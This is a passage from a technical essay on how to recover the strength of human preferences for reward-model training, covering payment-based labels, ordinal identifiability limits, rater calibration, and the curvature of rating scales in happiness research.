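where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The added amount $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero of Bradley-Terry rewards does no harm when developers maximise average reward. The multiplier $a$ must be the same for every prompt, because it sets the unit in which the model trades one prompt against another.

Slope is the distortion that matters here, because offsets cancel when one rater judges both responses to a prompt. A rater with twice the usual slope makes every improvement look twice as important. Raj's method gained mostly from correcting offsets, so we can infer little from its success about this use of magnitudes.

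### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength in money. A rater picks the better of two responses and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If $v$ is that amount, the loss for the reward model is

$$L=\big[(r_w-r_l)-v\big]^2.$$

One reason to measure preference strength in money rather than on a five-point scale is that a 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This assumes that value is proportional to money. If it is, and the data cover every pair of responses, maximising the resulting reward provably selects the best available language model.

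Five hired raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from public datasets. They entered amounts of money to show how strong their preferences were, but no money changed hands. Some entries instead use a unit in which a reference improvement is worth 1 and the rest are valued relative to it. The raters reported that entering an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than making a comparison alone. In one pair with a high value of 6.34, one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, but one was more formal and informative.

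Asking raters how much they would pay for the response they prefer can reverse the result of the earlier example, in which a Bradley-Terry model penalised a typo more than eleven times as much as a dangerous dose of a medicine. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters notice the dose and would each pay $50 for the safe response. The other 80 miss it, split evenly between the two responses, and would each pay $1 for the one they prefer. As before, 60 raters choose the safe response, but the average payment in its favour is now $10. If people would pay 10 cents to avoid the typo, the dose counts about a hundred times as much as the typo. A minority who notice a serious error can therefore outweigh a majority who miss it, but asking about payments doesn't help if nobody notices the error.

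### Putting raters on one scale

Raters may use money differently, just as they use rating scales differently. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which gives everyone's amounts the same spread. If one rater enters $1, $2 and $6 for three pairs and another enters $10, $20 and $60, their amounts are identical after this division.

This is a linear correction of each rater's slope, without shrinkage. It works if all raters see improvements of similar importance and make rating errors of similar size. If one rater receives more pairs in which a response has a serious error, dividing by that rater's standard deviation removes a real difference. The correction also understates careless raters' preferences, because their rating errors increase their standard deviation. If a rater's real preferences have a standard deviation of 3 and their rating errors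 have one of 4, the total is 5, and the real gaps come out 60% as large as they would without the errors.

The five raters averaged about 5,000 amounts each. If the amounts are normally distributed, the typical error in a rater's estimated standard deviation would be about 1%, so shrinkage would change almost nothing. With ten amounts per rater, the typical error would be about 24%. A developer with thousands of occasional raters would therefore have good reason to shrink each rater's estimated spread towards the average, as Raj does with slopes.

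### What the payments add

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether payments contain information that comparisons lack by training one language model with ordinary DPO and another with CDPO, their version of DPO that fits the payments. CDPO's squared error in predicting held-out payments was 55.92% lower than DPO's. The two errors would have been similar if the payments had been pure noise, or if DPO had already recovered preference strength from the comparisons.

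The test favours CDPO, however, because only CDPO was trained on payments. Squared error also penalises a model for using the wrong unit, even if the ratios of its gaps are right. The result is good evidence that payments follow a pattern a model can learn, but weaker evidence about how badly comparisons recover magnitude.

The payments also had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is indirect, because the model describes how judgements of a single pair vary, whereas the payments come from thousands of different pairs. Their distribution therefore also depends on how many of those pairs were close.

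In the most direct of three training experiments, raters judged whole language models. The two models differed on only three prompts, so a rater could compare the responses, enter payments, and then say which model was better overall. In 401 trials, CDPO, which uses the payments, favoured the model that the rater preferred 90.3% of the time, and DPO, which uses only the comparisons, did so 83.3% of the time. The two methods made the same choice in 88% of trials. In the other 48 trials, CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times, with a tie counted as right for both. Since the same rater supplied the payments and the overall verdict, the experiment did not test whether different people's payments are comparable.

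The second experiment was a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the true preference strengths. Mistral-7B, a small language model, reached a 50% higher average reward when trained with CDPO than with DPO, and its reward was higher after 2,000 steps of CDPO than after more than 14,000 steps of DPO. CDPO learned from exact strengths in this simulation, so its advantage would probably be smaller with real payments.

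For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same language model on the real payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
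| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Overall, CDPO ranked pairs of responses no more accurately than DPO. It did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style, as one would expect if the model learns from payments which tradeoffs to make. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but both models lost more than 90% of the time. The two models scored about the same on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

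The table has no margins of error. CDPO led on the payment-weighted measure at all three values of β, the weight that keeps the model near its starting point, but its lead was 4 points at the value in the table and 28 points at a smaller one.

### How much order alone can cost

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how much worse the wrong language model can be, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem leaves open. They suppose that a pretrained language model already has $m$ strategies for answering, such as answering directly or backtracking to check its steps, and that training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. The model can't tell some prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for many prompts that would ideally get different ones.

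In their analogy, prompts are voters and strategies are candidates. Suppose the direct strategy scores 5.2 on nine prompts but makes a mistake and scores 0 on a tenth, while the careful strategy scores 5 on all ten. The direct strategy wins nine of the ten comparisons, but it scores 46.8 in total and the careful one scores 50.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such losses can be much larger. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there are true scores for which the best obtainable model's average is at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ times the trained model's, where $m$ is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, and ignoring constants, training could achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible average. This bound holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

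The bound holds even if all raters agree, because the conflict is between prompts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio, called distortion, to measure the loss when users want different things.

Noise in people's choices doesn't necessarily help either. In the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which uses exponentials of the rewards, choice frequencies reveal differences in reward. But suppose that a response with true score $u_1$ beats one with true score $u_2$ with probability

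$$\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}.$$

This is also a Bradley-Terry model, and Zhao and colleagues prove that under it the loss can grow in proportion to $m$. The loss can exceed the earlier bound because this proof allows some prompts to have higher scores overall than others. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give a win rate of 67%, and so do scores of 0.8 and 0.4, although the second gap is 40 times as large. A developer can therefore calculate the ratio of two scores on one prompt from the choice frequencies, but not how much that prompt matters. Both formulas can fit the same choices equally well, so the developer can't tell from the choices which one describes the true scores.

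These are worst cases, and the problem may be less severe on real prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt trials, order usually led to the same choice as payments. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence, though, that comparisons penalise careful strategies. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater to choose between them. It chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. Human raters might choose differently, and developers can use an answer key to reward careful reasoning on questions like these anyway. The problem is more serious for tasks such as planning a trip, which have no answer key.

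### A few questions about strength

Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters could treat responses as tied unless one is significantly better, but this only suits tasks where coarse judgements are enough. Their more promising remedy is to add a small amount of data on strength of preference, such as flags on especially poor responses. They rely on a result about elections from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019). Each voter ranks $m$ candidates and can also be asked how much particular candidates are worth to them. On the order of $(\log m)^2$ such questions per voter are enough to keep the loss below a fixed factor, however many candidates there are.

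The method searches each voter's ranking for the last candidate worth at least a given fraction, such as half, of the voter's favourite. Each question halves the part of the ranking left to search. The method then assigns that fraction of the favourite's value to every candidate between the favourite and that point, repeats the search for smaller fractions, and elects the candidate with the highest total. With only one question per voter, the loss can still grow in proportion to $m$, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021).

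Prompts are the voters in this analogy, so developers would need these answers for every prompt. With 1,000 strategies and logarithms to base 2, $(\log m)^2$ is about 100, a tenth of the questions needed to value them all. With ten strategies it is about 11, which is more than the ten questions needed to value them all. Raters usually see only a few responses to each prompt, so developers might as well ask about every response.

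The result also holds if answers are wrong by up to a constant factor, so a rater who doubles every value does limited damage. Adding a constant can do more. If a rater adds 1 to values of 0.01 and 1, a hundredfold difference becomes roughly twofold. Amanatidis and colleagues show that voters can instead answer questions such as whether one candidate is at least twice as good as another. That may be easier than naming a value, but "twice as good" is meaningful only if quality has a natural zero.

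### Using ratings and comparisons together

SCoRa, a model by Fageot and colleagues, combines comparisons with easily collected ratings. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. If item $a$ has a score of $\theta_a$ and the imaginary item has a score of $\theta_0$, a comparison between items $a$ and $b$ depends on $\theta_a-\theta_b$, and a rating of $a$ depends on $\theta_a-\theta_0$. The model learns the threshold $\theta_0$ from the data along with the scores, which puts comparisons and ratings on one scale.

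SCoRa also shrinks its estimates of item scores towards zero but has no term for the rater. It applies the same threshold $\theta_0$ to everyone, so a thumbs-up from a lenient rater counts as much as one from a strict rater. Villemaud and colleagues studied the case in which each user has a separate, unknown threshold.

Combining ratings with comparisons gave Fageot and colleagues a large advantage only when the best items mattered most and the ratings determined which items were compared. Ratings measure every item against the same threshold, so they don't distinguish excellent items from very good ones well. In the simulation with the largest advantage, any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget did about equally well. All these results come from simulated raters who share one threshold.

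*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding the best few items on a small budget. At each step, the algorithm chooses the thumbs-up-or-down rating or comparison with the largest expected reduction in losses from selection mistakes per dollar. In the paper's simulations, ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and a comparison costs two or three times as much as a rating. The algorithm mostly buys ratings with the first half of the budget, then gradually switches to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

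Whether mixing ratings with comparisons beats comparisons alone depends on how much of the budget each comparison uses. When a comparison uses twice as much as a rating, the two approaches do about equally well. When this rises to three times as much, the loss from wrong selections grows by 57 to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88% with the mix. Ratings alone are always worse than the mix. The simple rule of using half the budget for ratings and half for comparisons comes close to the full algorithm in some settings, but the algorithm does better in 22 of 24.

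Goldberger and Rudi treat differences between raters as noise instead of estimating them. To check whether this matters, they simulated strict and lenient raters with thresholds half a standard deviation above and below the assumed one. The loss changed by between −7% and +3%, which could be chance. Differences in accuracy between raters raised the loss by 4 to 17%. However, leniency averaged out in these tests because every judgement came from a different rater, and it would not average out if one lenient rater supplied all the ratings for an item.

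### Noise, wealth and differences between people

A common reason for not asking about strength is that the answers may be too noisy. Whitfill and Slocum reply that money is a familiar unit and that their raters only had to value the difference between two responses. In their three-prompt trials, real people's payments helped despite the noise. Different raters agreed on the same pairs about 67% of the time, close to the 62.7% that Bansal and colleagues found for comparisons.

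But average payments are sensitive to extreme answers. In the typo example, a single rater who entered $5,000 would raise the average from about 10 cents to about $50. Dividing each rater's answers by their standard deviation limits this effect, because one very large answer also makes that rater's standard deviation very large.

Raters who never have to pay may also exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. The division fully corrects for a rater who doubles every amount, but it can't restore the ratios if raters exaggerate more about serious errors than about small ones.

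Wealth creates a similar difficulty. If a rich rater offers ten times as much as a poor one for every improvement, the division removes the difference. But value is plausibly proportional to money only for small sums. Someone with $200 to spare may offer 50 cents for better wording, but they can't offer a thousand times as much to avoid a fatal error. Payments therefore compress the largest gaps, which matter most in a trade between prompts, and a linear correction can't undo this because the scale is curved.

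Even accurate payments wouldn't settle how to weigh one person's strong preference against another's. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this question by assuming that developers want to satisfy a single preference, their own, so differences between raters are errors to correct. If raters really disagree about what matters, dividing by the standard deviation is a decision about whose preferences count, because it gives someone who thinks hardly any of the differences between responses are important as much influence as someone who thinks most of them are.

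*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does not compare strengths between people. It sorts each rater's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. Because it uses only the order of the reported strengths, it works for any distortion of a rater's scale that preserves that order. The order of the gaps still contains information about magnitude. If a rater prefers A to B about as strongly as B to C, then B must lie about halfway between A and C.

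So far, people's own reports of strength have added little to this method. In the MultiPref dataset, 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. When Kaufmann and colleagues used these labels, the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they instead measured strength by how many of four raters agreed, the score rose by 3.0 points. So in this dataset, a crude choice frequency was a better guide to strength than asking. They suggest that self-reports are noisy and that too few comparisons had different labels to rank against each other. Two labels also leave little room to express strength, so payments or finer labels might do better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) builds finer labels, such as "significantly better", into the reward model's loss.

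## Whether magnitudes can be recovered when distortions are not linear or not stable

Raj's fitted lines, Tan and colleagues' shared items, and Whitfill and Slocum's payments can all recover magnitude if each rater's scores are close to a linear function of quality. Wang and Shah assume only that scores rise with quality, but their estimator helps only with order. No estimator could recover magnitude from that assumption alone, because very different magnitudes can produce exactly the same scores.

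### Why unknown scales hide magnitude

In Wang and Shah's setting, rater $j$ gives response $i$ the score $f_j(x_i)$, and $f_j$ can be any increasing function. Take any increasing function $h$ that has an inverse, and define new qualities and new scales:

$$x_i'=h(x_i),\qquad f_j'(x)=f_j\big(h^{-1}(x)\big).$$

The new scores are

$$f_j'(x_i')=f_j\big(h^{-1}(h(x_i))\big)=f_j(x_i),$$

so every score stays the same. The new scales also rise with quality, so they are as permissible as the old ones. Since $h$ can stretch or squeeze any gap, no estimator can work out the gaps from the scores. Only the order survives, because an increasing function never reverses it. This proof uses Wang and Shah's definitions, but it is not one of their theorems.

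Suppose an accurate rater scores responses of quality 2, 4 and 8 as 2, 4 and 8. A rater with a curved scale could give the same three scores to responses of quality 2, 5 and 6. The second gap in quality is twice the first for the accurate rater's responses, but a third of it for the other rater's. Adding raters doesn't distinguish these cases, because the same $h$ works for all raters at once. Repeated ratings don't either if raters' errors enter after they apply their scales, because the scores then depend on quality only through $f_j(x_i)$, which $h$ leaves unchanged.

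Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, also notes that a model that lets each rater's scale take any shape is not identifiable without further assumptions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar limit for comparisons of an agent's behaviour. If raters never make mistakes, even unlimited comparisons reveal only ordinal information about the rewards.

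*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to choose the better action. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one that leads to a win or to a loss of 10 with equal probability. People who compare the outcomes will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 5 or 50. But the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10.

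The proof also extends a result by Zhao and colleagues to ratings. They showed that training on comparisons alone can choose a language model far worse than the best available one. Suppose each prompt has a different rater, who gives the worst response a 1, the next a 2, and so on. For any true values in that order, some increasing scale produces exactly these scores. The ratings then contain no more information than comparisons, and the loss can be just as large.

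### Straight scales and shared responses

Developers can rule out most choices of $h$ by assuming that scales are linear. If a rater's scale must be a straight line both before and after the change, $h$ must be a straight line across the responses that the rater scored, so it preserves the ratios of the gaps between them. Raters must also have scored some of the same responses, or nothing connects one rater's responses with another's.

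*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) studies panels whose assessors differ only in their offsets. It links each assessor to every object they scored. The objects' fitted values are unique, up to one constant added to all of them, if and only if the links form a single connected network. One shared response is therefore enough to connect two raters.

If raters also have different slopes, Tan and colleagues' proof requires two shared responses for each join. Suppose rater 1 scores A and B as 2 and 4, and rater 2 scores B and C as 4 and 8. If both are accurate, the qualities are 2, 4 and 8. But if rater 1 is accurate and rater 2's scores are four times the quality minus 12, C's quality is 5.

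Correcting offsets can greatly reduce the number of assessors needed when the assumption is right. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors who scored 3,000 objects out of 100, with offsets that had a standard deviation of 15 points. When two assessors scored each object, plain averages were wrong by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with plain averaging, but two or three with estimated offsets. Weighting each score by the assessor's stated confidence removed about one more point of error.

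Results on real scores are less impressive. Tan and colleagues tested their method on students' grades for each other's homework, treating the teaching assistants' average grade as the truth. They used each method to select the better half of the submissions. Uncorrected averages found 80.9% of that half, and the linear version of their method found 82.2%. The more flexible version, which assumed only that each grader's scores rise with quality, found 78.5%, less than the uncorrected averages.

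Developers can partly check whether raters' scales are linear. If two raters with linear scales score the same three responses without noise, the ratio of the gaps between the scores must be the same for both raters. But this check cannot detect a curve that all raters share. Suppose every rater reports the square of the quality divided by 10. The raters agree and a linear model fits without error, but for responses of quality 2, 4 and 8 it estimates the ratio of the gaps as 1:4 instead of 1:2.

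### Responses of known quality

Anchors, which are responses whose quality developers already know, can reveal a shared curve. Tan and colleagues' method accepts them as extra constraints. Suppose a rater with the squared scale scores an anchor of quality 4 at 1.6, an anchor of quality 6 at 3.6, and a new response at 2.5. Whatever the shape of the scale, the new response's quality must be between 4 and 6. A straight line between the anchors puts it at 4.9, close to the true value of 5. More anchors would narrow the range further.

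The difficulty is finding out how far apart the anchors are. If developers know only the anchors' order, $h$ can move them along with everything else. A single reference answer, like those that Reflection's raters use, sets a zero for each prompt but no unit. Raters also have to know enough about an anchor's subject to score it. Someone who rates answers about law may not be able to judge an anchor about organic chemistry. MacKay and colleagues warn that calibrating assessors on a common set beforehand would not work well when the objects being assessed cover more subjects than one assessor knows.

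Choices between gambles could in principle supply the distances. Skalse and colleagues use a classic result that such choices determine values up to a slope and an offset. Suppose a rater is indifferent between getting response B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 1/3 and A otherwise. B's value then lies a third of the way from A's to C's, as it does when A, B and C have qualities 2, 4 and 8. This method assumes that people judge gambles by their average value, and it requires much more thought from raters than picking the better response.

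### Noise that comes before the scale

Magnitude can also survive a curved scale if raters' errors affect how they perceive quality, instead of the number they write down. Tan and colleagues use this model:

$$y_{ij}=f_j(x_i+\varepsilon_{ij}).$$

Rater $j$ scores response 1 above response 2 exactly when $x_1+\varepsilon_{1j}>x_2+\varepsilon_{2j}$, however curved the rater's scale is. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, raters order two responses correctly 73% of the time when their qualities differ by 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Developers could therefore calculate quality gaps from how often the order of the scores reverses. The function $h$ is no longer a problem, because curving the qualities would also change the shape of the noise, which the model fixes.

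Other models of ratings and test answers depend on similar assumptions. In *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), the chance of a particular answer on an educational test follows a logistic curve, and only linear changes to the students' abilities leave those chances the same. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the parameters of a statistical model of AI evaluation in which some raters score single responses and others compare two. Every combination of language model, prompt and rater must have a chance of appearing in the data, and one language model must serve as the reference point.

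The cost of this approach is having to know the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that comparisons reveal magnitude only because of the precise structure of the noise they assume, and that many other kinds of noise lack this property. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how much goes wrong without it. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the reward gap, multiplied by how much attention the rater pays, plus a default that pulls the rater towards one response regardless of reward. A 73% preference, which has log-odds of 1, then has many explanations:

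| Reward gap | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, most raters choose the worse response. Collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model can't distinguish these explanations. Even without defaults, if attention can differ from pair to pair, every set of rewards that ranks the majority's choice higher in each pair fits the data equally well.

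This approach also gives ratings little advantage over comparisons, because it uses a rater's scores only to see which response scored higher. Developers could have learned that by asking for a comparison.

### The average rater's scale

A simpler option is to average ratings from people chosen at random. Raban assumes that raters are independent draws from a fixed population and that their scales are right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)]=x$. If all raters also agree on the order of the responses, the mean rating approaches the true quality as the number of raters grows, however curved the individual scales are.

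Assuming that raters' scales are right on average partly defines what quality means. Suppose half of all raters report a response's quality and the other half report its square divided by 10. Responses of quality 2, 4 and 8 then get mean ratings of 1.2, 2.8 and 7.2, so the second gap is 2.75 times the first instead of twice the first. We cannot tell from the scores alone which ratio is correct. Developers who use the mean choose to measure magnitude on the average rater's scale.

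Wang and Shah's counterexample, in which comparing mean scores does no better than guessing, is consistent with Raban's result because the counterexample's population changes as raters are added. The largest offset rises from 15 with 6 raters to 4,950 with 100, so the average offset never converges. In a fixed population with a finite average offset, each person's influence shrinks as the sample grows. The average is always finite when the rating scale has a top and a bottom.

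The number of raters needed can be large. With the offsets and noise Raj estimated on PRISM, the mean of three random people's ratings would typically be off by about 15 points on the 100-point scale, and the mean of 100 people's ratings by 2.6.

Raban also shows that the mean fails to recover quality when some raters reverse the order of the responses. In his example, this does not change the ratios of the gaps. If a tenth of raters reverse the whole scale, every gap in the mean ratings shrinks to 80% of its true size. The ratios would change if people disagreed more about some responses than about others, since only the gaps involving those responses would shrink.

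Raban's alternative replaces each rating with the average rating that people give at the same position among their own ratings. A 9 indicates an exceptional film if the person usually gives films between 3 and 7, but a film in the bottom half if they give half of all films a 9 and the other half a 10. For AI responses, this would work only if raters judged sets of similar quality. Otherwise, the method would treat a rater who happened to receive excellent responses as lenient.

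### Scales that change over time

Drift can be a worse problem than a curved scale. If a rater's offset could change freely between any two ratings, any set of qualities would fit any set of scores, because the offsets could account for any difference between them. We then could not recover even the order of the qualities. Every model of drift therefore has to restrict how the offset can change.

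The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a model for assessments by human raters, constrains each rater's sequence of judgements. It fixes the mean of one term at zero for the rater's first judgement and links later values to the ability of the person the rater judged just before. It can describe a rater who becomes stricter after seeing excellent work, but only if the drift follows the pattern the model assumes.

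Developers could also show raters the same few responses at intervals and see whether the scores change. The difference between two consecutive ratings needs less correction, because a slowly drifting offset is nearly the same in both and mostly cancels.

### Testing the ordering guarantee

Wang and Shah's guarantee concerns only order, so it still holds when scales are curved, but other departures from their assumptions can break it. In the earlier example, the items had qualities of 0.8 and 0.3, one rater was accurate, and the other added 1. The percentages in this table and its discussion are new calculations using Wang and Shah's estimator with $w(g)=g/(1+g)$, not results from their paper.

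| Situation | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|
| Original example | 56.7% |
| The lenient rater adds 1 or 2, regardless of who scores which item | 54.8% |
| The lenient rater always gets the worse item | 33.3% |
| Neither rater is lenient, but both add 0.7 to the worse item for its length | 41.7% |
| As in the original example, but both raters round down to whole numbers | 50.0% |

The guarantee still holds under drift that is unrelated to the assignment, because the theorem applies separately to each state of the rater. The estimator succeeds 56.7% of the time with an offset of 1 and 52.9% with an offset of 2. But if the worse item always arrives later, when both raters have become 0.7 points more lenient, the scores are the same as in the example with length, so the success rate is again 41.7%. This could happen if developers collected responses from different language models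 in different months.

Random assignment matters more when offsets are large. If the lenient rater gets the better item only 40% of the time, the estimator still succeeds 52% of the time with an offset of 1, but only 41.1% of the time with an offset of 10. Developers may cause such imbalances by sending difficult prompts to experts, who may also be stricter.

### When raters reward something other than quality

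In the example with length, both raters give the worse item a 1.0 and the better item a 0.8, so their rankings are wrong too. Wang and Shah's proof does not cover these scores, because no increasing function of quality could produce them.

A smaller bias would not break the guarantee. The proof requires only that the amounts by which the two raters would score the better item above the worse one add up to a positive number. If both raters add 0.2 for length instead of 0.7, each still scores the better item 0.3 higher, and the estimator succeeds 61.5% of the time. If one rater adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, the first scores the worse item 0.2 higher, but the second scores the better item 0.5 higher, and the estimator succeeds 54.2% of the time.

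Ratings alone may not show whether such a bias exists. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, study Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users rate fact-checking notes. In their simplified model, the score that reviewer $j$ gives note $i$ is

$$y_{ij}=x_i+u_jv_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the note's quality, $v_i$ its political leaning and $u_j$ the reviewer's. For any number $\gamma$, adding $\gamma v_i$ to each note's quality and subtracting $\gamma$ from each reviewer's leaning leaves every score unchanged.

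In their example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left ($v=-1$), and note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right ($v=1$). With $\gamma=1$, A's quality becomes −0.2 and B's becomes 1.6, which reverses their order. Yet a reviewer whose leaning changes from −0.5 to −1.5 gives A a score of 1.3 both before and after. Gamba and colleagues prove that no method can recover quality from such ratings without deciding which reviewers count as neutral. The standard algorithm sets the neutral point implicitly by penalising large parameter values, which moves it towards the average reviewer.

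The same reasoning applies to AI responses if $v_i$ is length and $u_j$ is how much a rater likes long answers. Developers can measure length and see that one rater likes it more than another. But the ratings cannot show whether the average rater likes length too much or whether longer answers really are better, so the Amazon and Reflection teams decide that themselves when they choose a length penalty.

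### When coarse scales produce ties

Rounding removes the advantage in the table's last row because each rater gives both items the same score. The accurate rater gives both a 0 and the lenient rater gives both a 1, so the scores depend only on who rated which item. Ties like these weaken Wang and Shah's guarantee on discrete scales.

The result depends on where the steps fall. If both raters round to the nearest whole number, the accurate one rates the items 1 and 0, and the lenient one rates them 2 and 1. The success rate is then 66.7%, higher than without rounding.

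Noise can also restore the advantage. Suppose the scale starts at 0 and each rater's impression of an item varies evenly by up to half a point in either direction before they round it down. The better item then sometimes reaches the next whole number when the worse one would not, and the success rate becomes 57.5%.

### Where the theorem could help a reward model

Wang and Shah's theorem helps only when developers compare scores from different raters, because one rater's scores for two responses already give their order unless the scores are equal.

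User ratings are an obvious candidate, since each user normally sees one response. Users choose their own prompts, so developers cannot treat those who ask about tax and those who ask for poems as randomly assigned groups. But developers can randomly choose which of two language models answers each user. This resembles Wang and Shah's A/B test, and the scores can help show which model is better as long as users broadly agree. However, this comparison does not provide the labels for individual responses that a reward model needs for training.

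Comparing responses to different prompts is closer to what a reward model could use. Bradley-Terry rewards are weak here because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, they are comparable only between responses or features that similar training comparisons connect. If every comparison is between two poems or between two programs, the data do not show whether a given poem is better than a given program. Ratings could connect the two groups, but if everyone marks programs a point lower than equally good poems, the bias depends on the item, and the guarantee can fail.

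Even a correct ranking across prompts would not show which improvements matter most. To find out, developers could apply the theorem to how strongly raters say they prefer one response to another, a use Wang and Shah do not discuss. Each item would then be a pair of responses, its quality would be the size of the improvement from one to the other, and its score would be what the rater would pay for that improvement. The theorem requires only that each rater offers more for larger improvements and that pairs are assigned to raters at random.

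Suppose one improvement is worth 3 and another is worth 1, and one rater enters the true amounts while the other enters ten times as much. Choosing the larger payment would identify the larger improvement half the time, while Wang and Shah's estimator would do so 52.3% of the time. The function $h$ can still distort the sizes of the improvements but not their order, and the order of enough gaps limits what their ratios can be. ResponseRank uses this kind of information only within each rater's own comparisons, so it may leave some of the information in payments from different raters unused.

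## How people actually use rating scales

Corrections such as Raj's work best if each rater's scale is close to linear and stays the same for a while. Wang and Shah's theorem requires only that a person's scores put responses in the same order as that person's own ranking. Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from happiness surveys and the evaluation of machine translation, and a smaller part from ratings of AI responses.

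### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists often ask people how happy they are on a scale with a few steps, then compare the average answers of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, objected that these comparisons depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the steps. They proved that some increasing change of scale will almost always reverse which group is happier on average.

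The same thing can happen with AI responses. Suppose raters call all of model A's responses fair, but call 45% of model B's poor and 55% good. If poor, fair and good count as 1, 2 and 3, model B has the higher average rating, 2.1 to 2. If a fair response is really three-quarters of the way from poor to good, the values should be 1, 2.5 and 3, and model A has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.1.

Bond and Lang found that several well-known conclusions depend on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which stretches the top of the scale. These include the Easterlin paradox, the claim that people do not become happier as their country becomes richer, and conclusions about whether men have become happier relative to women.

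A reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, gives a simple test for when a reversal is possible. For two language models, the test compares the share of each model's responses rated above each step of the scale. If one model has the larger share above every step, it has the higher average whatever increasing values the steps are given. In the example, model A has more responses above poor (100% against 55%) but fewer above fair (0% against 55%), so which model has the higher average depends on the values chosen.

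Magnitudes are more sensitive to how people space the points on a rating scale. If one change to a language model lifts 20% of its responses from a 3 to a 4, and another lifts 10% from a 3 to a 4, the first is worth twice as much however the points are spaced. But if the second change instead lifts 10% from a 4 to a 5, the comparison depends on how large the step from 4 to 5 is relative to the step from 3 to 4.

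### How curved the scales are

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how uneven people's steps are by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

In one survey, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number on the scale, and moved the sliders until the distances between them matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen would not suggest equal steps. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness score was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5.

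Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it can still distort magnitudes badly. An 11-point scale scores 0.17 if five of its ten steps are three times as large as the other five. Suppose a rater with such a scale gives three responses a 2, a 4 and an 8. If large and small steps alternate, the gap in quality between the second and third responses is twice the gap between the first and second, as the scores suggest. If the five large steps are all at the top, it is five times as large.

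Averaging over raters should reduce the curve, because people's steps were uneven in different places, but it may not remove it completely. In another survey, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated the average height of the people who gave each rating, and the steps between these averages had an unevenness of 0.14. Some of that could be chance, since few people choose the ends of the scale.

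To see how much curvature matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. Some order-preserving change of scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but a change as mild as the ones people reported could reverse only about 25%. Such a mild change could reverse almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment varied substantially even under mild changes.

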